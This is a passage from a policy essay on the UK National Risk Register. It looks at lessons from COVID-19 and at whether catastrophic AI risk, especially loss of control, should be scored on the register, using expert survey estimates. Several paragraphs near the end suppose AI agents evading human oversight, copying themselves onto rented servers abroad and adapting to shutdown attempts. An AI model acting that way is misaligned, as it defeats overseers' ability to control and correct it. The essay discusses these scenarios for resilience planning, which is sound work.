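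The government has adopted some of the supervision but little of the independence. Under the lead-department model, one department is in charge of preparing for each risk. In its January 2025 response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) rejected Hallett's call to abolish this model for the largest emergencies and instead gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks at impact level 5. Hallett pressed the point in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The minister, McFadden (2025), replied in *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* that a review would address how to bring in more independent scrutiny. The model was still in use in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Independent chairs now lead the panels that review each risk, but these panels review assessments rather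 than plans. The government has also introduced five Chief Resilience Officers, but despite the similar title, they belong to a scheme for local resilience forums.

### What one pandemic can prove

The critics admit they have the benefit of hindsight, which affects some of their criticisms more than others. Hindsight makes it easier to argue that the influenza strategy should have covered lockdowns, which few people had imagined on a national scale. The missing SARS plan would count as a failure without hindsight, because the government had stated in its own documents that the plan existed.

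A single pandemic also can't show how often the register is wrong. That would require comparing many entries, over many years, with what happened. Officials would have to publish numbers, which Hilton credits them with doing for disease. If the 2017 register had said only that a new disease could be "serious", it would have been much harder to criticise.

Outsiders did no better at judging preparedness. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, compiled by Johns Hopkins University and others, rated the UK among the best-prepared countries in the world. The critics themselves say that places hit by SARS in the early 2000s had better plans for COVID-19. This suggests that experience helped those places more than careful assessment did, but governments can't learn about existential risks from experience.

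### Disease X

The 2026 register has an entry for a pandemic caused by "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen nobody has identified yet. Officials give it a 5–25% chance over five years and an impact of 5, and assume that up to half the population falls ill. Smaller outbreaks of diseases like Ebola have a separate entry.

Officials have learned from COVID-19 not to assume that a pandemic will be influenza. They now plan for all five routes by which diseases spread: respiratory, oral, sexual or blood-borne, contact, and carriers like mosquitoes. A new coronavirus would easily fit the register's pandemic entry.

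The longer record supports the high likelihood, even without COVID-19. Hallett's list of past pandemics includes three respiratory ones since 1889 that each killed more than 100,000 people in the UK, in 1889–94, in 1918–20 and from 2020. That gives roughly a 10% chance in any five years. Excluding COVID-19 lowers it to about 7%, still in the same band. These are crude estimates from very few events, but officials could have made the 7% estimate in 2017.

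The habit of preparing for the last disaster shows more in which risks get attention. In its guide to the register, the UK Government gives COVID-19 as the reason for prioritising future pandemics. Half the population falls ill, as in the old influenza scenario, but the guide gives no fatality rate, so readers can't tell whether anyone has planned for a disease that spreads like COVID-19 and kills like Ebola. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. These are rough personal estimates, but if they are close to right, another COVID-19 isn't the main thing to fear.

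Hilton, Ord and Belfield warned in July 2020 that a government that responded only by preparing better for pandemics would be repeating its mistake. The government has since gone somewhat further. In its guidance, the Cabinet Office now tells departments to consider several scenarios for every kind of risk, and ministers promised in 2025 that by 2026 they would pilot an assessment based on preparedness instead of likelihood. But they kept the single reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. Their example of more varied scenarios was also about health. They cited the work behind the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which examines health threats in more detail than the national register does.

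## Does the argument hold for catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is a harder case for the critics than volcanoes or coronaviruses because the UK government hasn't overlooked it. Officials have named AI as a risk since at least 2023, and a minister has told Parliament that one department keeps scenarios for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The dispute is about where those scenarios belong. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, and it leaves chronic risks off the register's matrix however likely or deadly they are.

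### Who applied the argument to AI

The 2020 study was about risk management in general, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk doesn't mention AI in its summary of the findings and recommendations. In their July 2020 submission, the Centre and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that officials can't assess new technology by looking at past events. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton gave "risks from new technologies" as an example of what a two-year horizon misses.

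CSER applied the argument to AI in September 2021, when the Cabinet Office was consulting on a National Resilience Strategy. The Cabinet Office had suggested that it might not be feasible to plan for unlikely existential risks. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, called this untenable. They accepted it for exploding stars, but thought that many existential risks were likely enough to plan for, and their list included AI whose goals conflict with people's. They also pointed out that small yearly risks add up. In some models, the chance of nuclear war is as high as 1.17% a year, or nearly 60% over a lifetime.

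The researchers' AI requests were mostly about monitoring and prevention. They wanted the government to track AI research and deployed systems itself, because they considered its usual method of convening experts too slow and piecemeal. They also wanted developers to be able to prove their safety claims through outside audits and shared incident reports, especially for AI in critical infrastructure. They asked officials to include existential risks in any risk assessment, but neither of their two AI recommendations on assessing risk was to add an entry to the register.

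CSER's later briefing, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, made a similar case. Ord signed it with the heads of CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks. They warned that human-level AI could be globally catastrophic if its objectives didn't match people's. They asked for an NSRA that covered risks well beyond two years ahead, a Chief Risk Officer, better tracking of AI progress and more technical experts in government.

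CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lists AI first among ten areas for improvement. CLTR objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, and said AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. These are all examples of AI aggravating other risks, which the government has since told risk owners to consider. CLTR's general requests may matter more for loss of control. It wanted a named department or team to own each risk, deadlines for reducing it, and an assessment of how quickly it could develop. It also wanted officials to assess chronic risks, including extreme ones, over 15 to 25 years.

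A loss-of-control entry therefore goes further than any of these specific AI requests. It is a natural next step from the critics' principles, but the 2020 interviews and the experience of COVID-19 support it only indirectly.

### How the government classifies AI

The government acknowledged the most extreme version of the risk early. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, which Maas and colleagues praised, it promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The term means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but with goals that differ from theirs.

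The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) puts AI in a different category from the emergencies it scores. It has a short section on chronic risks, and Professional Security reported that officials cited "AI systems and capabilities" as one, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The Cabinet Office said it left chronic risks out of the main list to keep the register usable for people who plan for emergencies. But according to CLTR, the government recognised even then that AI risks were both chronic and acute.

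The UK Government then included AI in its *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered the "full spectrum" of AI risks to the UK, including loss of control. He didn't say whether the next register would include those scenarios, how officials had scored them, who was responsible for acting on them or what plans existed.

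In its July 2026 guide to the new register, the UK Government still gave AI as an example of a chronic risk. It said it was monitoring how AI affected the risks on the register, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. It listed three new entries under the heading "technology and AI": a digital resilience failure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure and a disruption of data infrastructure. None of the new entries that the government or Infosecurity Magazine described is a loss-of-control incident. The classified NSRA could still contain one that the government hasn't published.

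### Trend or emergency?

The government's position is easy to defend for AI as a whole. AI affects fraud, employment, warfare and medicine in different ways, mostly gradually, and no single worst-case scenario could sensibly cover them all. Asking every risk owner how AI changes their risk may also identify more dangers than a single AI entry would, because specialists, such as the people who assess cyber attacks, know their own risks best.

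But a chronic risk can still produce acute events. Climate change is a chronic risk, for example, and the register has separate entries for the floods and heatwaves it makes worse. AI can likewise be a chronic risk while a particular AI incident is an acute one. The argument therefore depends on whether the register already covers the incidents that matter. Cyber attacks and attacks with biological or chemical weapons have their own entries, and officials can raise the likelihood ratings as AI improves, so the register mostly covers deliberate misuse, but it covers loss of control less well.

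In October 2026 the government itself described such an incident in a way that seems to fit an acute risk better than a chronic one. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned of major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that perform complex tasks with little human supervision. It said that such an incident "could play out quicker and wider" than the major incidents governments are designed to handle.

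Loss of control also fits badly into the register's separate methods for malicious risks and accidents. An AI agent that breaks into computer systems behaves like an attacker, but there may be no person or state behind it whose intentions analysts can study. It also differs from an accident such as a burst pipe, because it could adapt when engineers try to stop it. An AI incident could therefore fall between the entries for cyber attacks and digital failures, much as COVID-19 fell between two disease entries.

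A moderate loss-of-control incident would have many of the same consequences as risks already in the registers, such as lost data and interrupted services. The main difference would be in the response. A stockpile of bottled water would help people cope with the disruption, but it wouldn't help anyone stop an AI agent. If the agent had copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, someone would have to find the copies, persuade or compel the hosting companies to shut them down, and decide how much legitimate computing to switch off in the process.

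A register entry would achieve much less against an existential catastrophe. Officials would probably exclude the most extreme version as a highly unlikely variation, and if they included it, it would get the same score of 5 as a failure of the water supply. An emergency plan also assumes that people will still be able to carry it out. If AI could permanently take that ability away, most of the useful work has to happen beforehand. The monitoring and audits that Maas and colleagues proposed would therefore do more against the worst outcomes than an entry would.

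A government can assess AI risk without first deciding whether it is acute or chronic, as the United States has done. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 led to RAND's 30-year assessment, which was commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. RAND's analysts drew out implications for officials who write strategies and plans. The assessment brought AI to the attention of the agency that handles national emergencies, though it is not itself a plan.

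### Where AI would go on the matrix

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides estimates that can be tried on the UK matrix. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel typically answers the same questions more than once and sees a summary of the group's views in between. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons development. For each one, they estimated the chance that the harm by 2030 would reach each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

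The researchers asked for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 risks in two futures. In the first, where governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. In the second, where they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average was still above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks. AI systems pursuing unintended goals, the category closest to loss of control, isn't among those five, so its average in the second future should be between 5% and 10%.

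A 10% chance over five years falls in the register's 5–25% band. If the catastrophe also scored 5 for impact, it would share a square with a future pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure, the only two entries there in the 2026 edition. No entry combines a higher likelihood with the same impact, so on these figures a catastrophic AI risk would be joint top of the register.

The old likelihood cut-off would not exclude catastrophic AI risk. The experts' estimate of a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 1 in 48, while the cut-off was 1 in 100,000. The estimate could be a thousand times too high and the risk would still qualify. The critics' usual complaint about improbable disasters therefore matters less for AI than the rule that separates chronic risks from acute ones. Someone who thinks the estimate is 10,000 times too high would disagree, but would have to justify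 that much confidence.

However, the position on the matrix depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe and where the harm falls. The MIT researchers' examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and intangible harm comparable to a collapse of democratic norms. UK officials mainly score harm inside the UK. The table uses the impact scales in Hilton's 2021 evidence to show what happens to the 10% estimate under three simple assumptions.

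| Assumed catastrophe | UK share of the harm | Likelihood band | Impact score on that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths, spread evenly across the world's population | About 8,400 deaths | 5–25% | 5 |
| $100 billion in losses, spread in proportion to the size of each economy | About £2.5 billion | 5–25% | 4 |
| 1 million deaths, but classed as a malicious risk and so assessed over two years | About 8,400 deaths | 1–5% | 5 |

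Only the first version ends up beside the pandemic. In the second, the loss is too small for the top economic score. In the third, the shorter window cuts the chance to about 4%, assuming the risk is steady. If the risk grows as AI improves, the chance over the next two years would be lower still. An even spread may understate the harm to the UK, because the experts thought finance was one of the most vulnerable sectors and the UK has a large finance sector.

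The breadth of the definition probably explains some of the high estimates, since a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the estimates imply a lower figure, but it's doubtful that most of the panel expected anything close to that if "catastrophe" meant a million deaths.

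These figures are also averages of opinions. If nine experts say 4% and one says 64%, the average is 10%, although nine of the ten think the risk is less than half that. Many members of the panel work on AI risk or AI governance, and people who expect little harm from AI are less likely to choose those jobs. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

The survey is therefore good evidence that experts can score AI risks, but it provides little evidence of what the scores should be. To get a better estimate, officials would have to write a much narrower scenario, specify the damage to the UK and ask experts how likely it is. They already do this for other risks with little history. The estimate might be well below 10%, but that would be a better reason for a low score than calling the risk chronic.

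The researchers conclude that under most established approaches to risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and trigger compulsory measures. But a high score in the UK register doesn't in itself oblige anyone to reduce a risk, and that would also apply to an AI entry.

### Preparing without an entry

The October 2026 measures show that the government can start preparing for loss of control without a public entry. The Cabinet Office says the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers will explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They will also look at how to identify and report near misses, and plan to support methods for checking developers' claims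 about how they built and tested their systems.

This is close to what CSER requested in 2021, and arguably more useful than a square on the risk matrix. Near-miss reports would be especially valuable because they are the best available substitute for a history of disasters. If officials knew how often AI agents had escaped their operators' control and how far each incident had spread, they could rely less on surveys to score the risk.

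Most of the measures are still plans, though. The government has committed to exploring legal changes and says it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators. The most concrete achievement it announced was in ordinary cyber defence, where two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

The government also conceded that responding to a major incident with AI agents would require "new expertise and capabilities". This weakens its argument that preparing for common consequences covers unlisted risks. Planners could identify the missing capabilities without agreeing on how likely such an incident is. They could ask, for example, whether anyone in government can detect an agent spreading between networks, and who has the legal power to order a data centre to disconnect it.

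An entry would have some benefits that a departmental register may not. Local resilience forums and utilities would see the scenario, specialist panels would review it, and outsiders could criticise any published numbers, as Hilton and others did with the "up to 100" deaths from new diseases. The extra work would be modest, since the 2026 edition already has eight linked scenarios and officials could attach loss of control to an existing cyber or digital entry. The Lords committee worried that the assessment was already too long, which is a reason to prefer one linked scenario to a whole set of AI entries.

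An entry in the register doesn't guarantee good preparation, as the case of influenza shows. For AI, the more urgent question is whether plans exist for the scenarios that Jarvis mentioned, and whether they would be as hard to find as the one for SARS. Parliament could ask to see the loss-of-control plans before the next edition of the register, in private if necessary.
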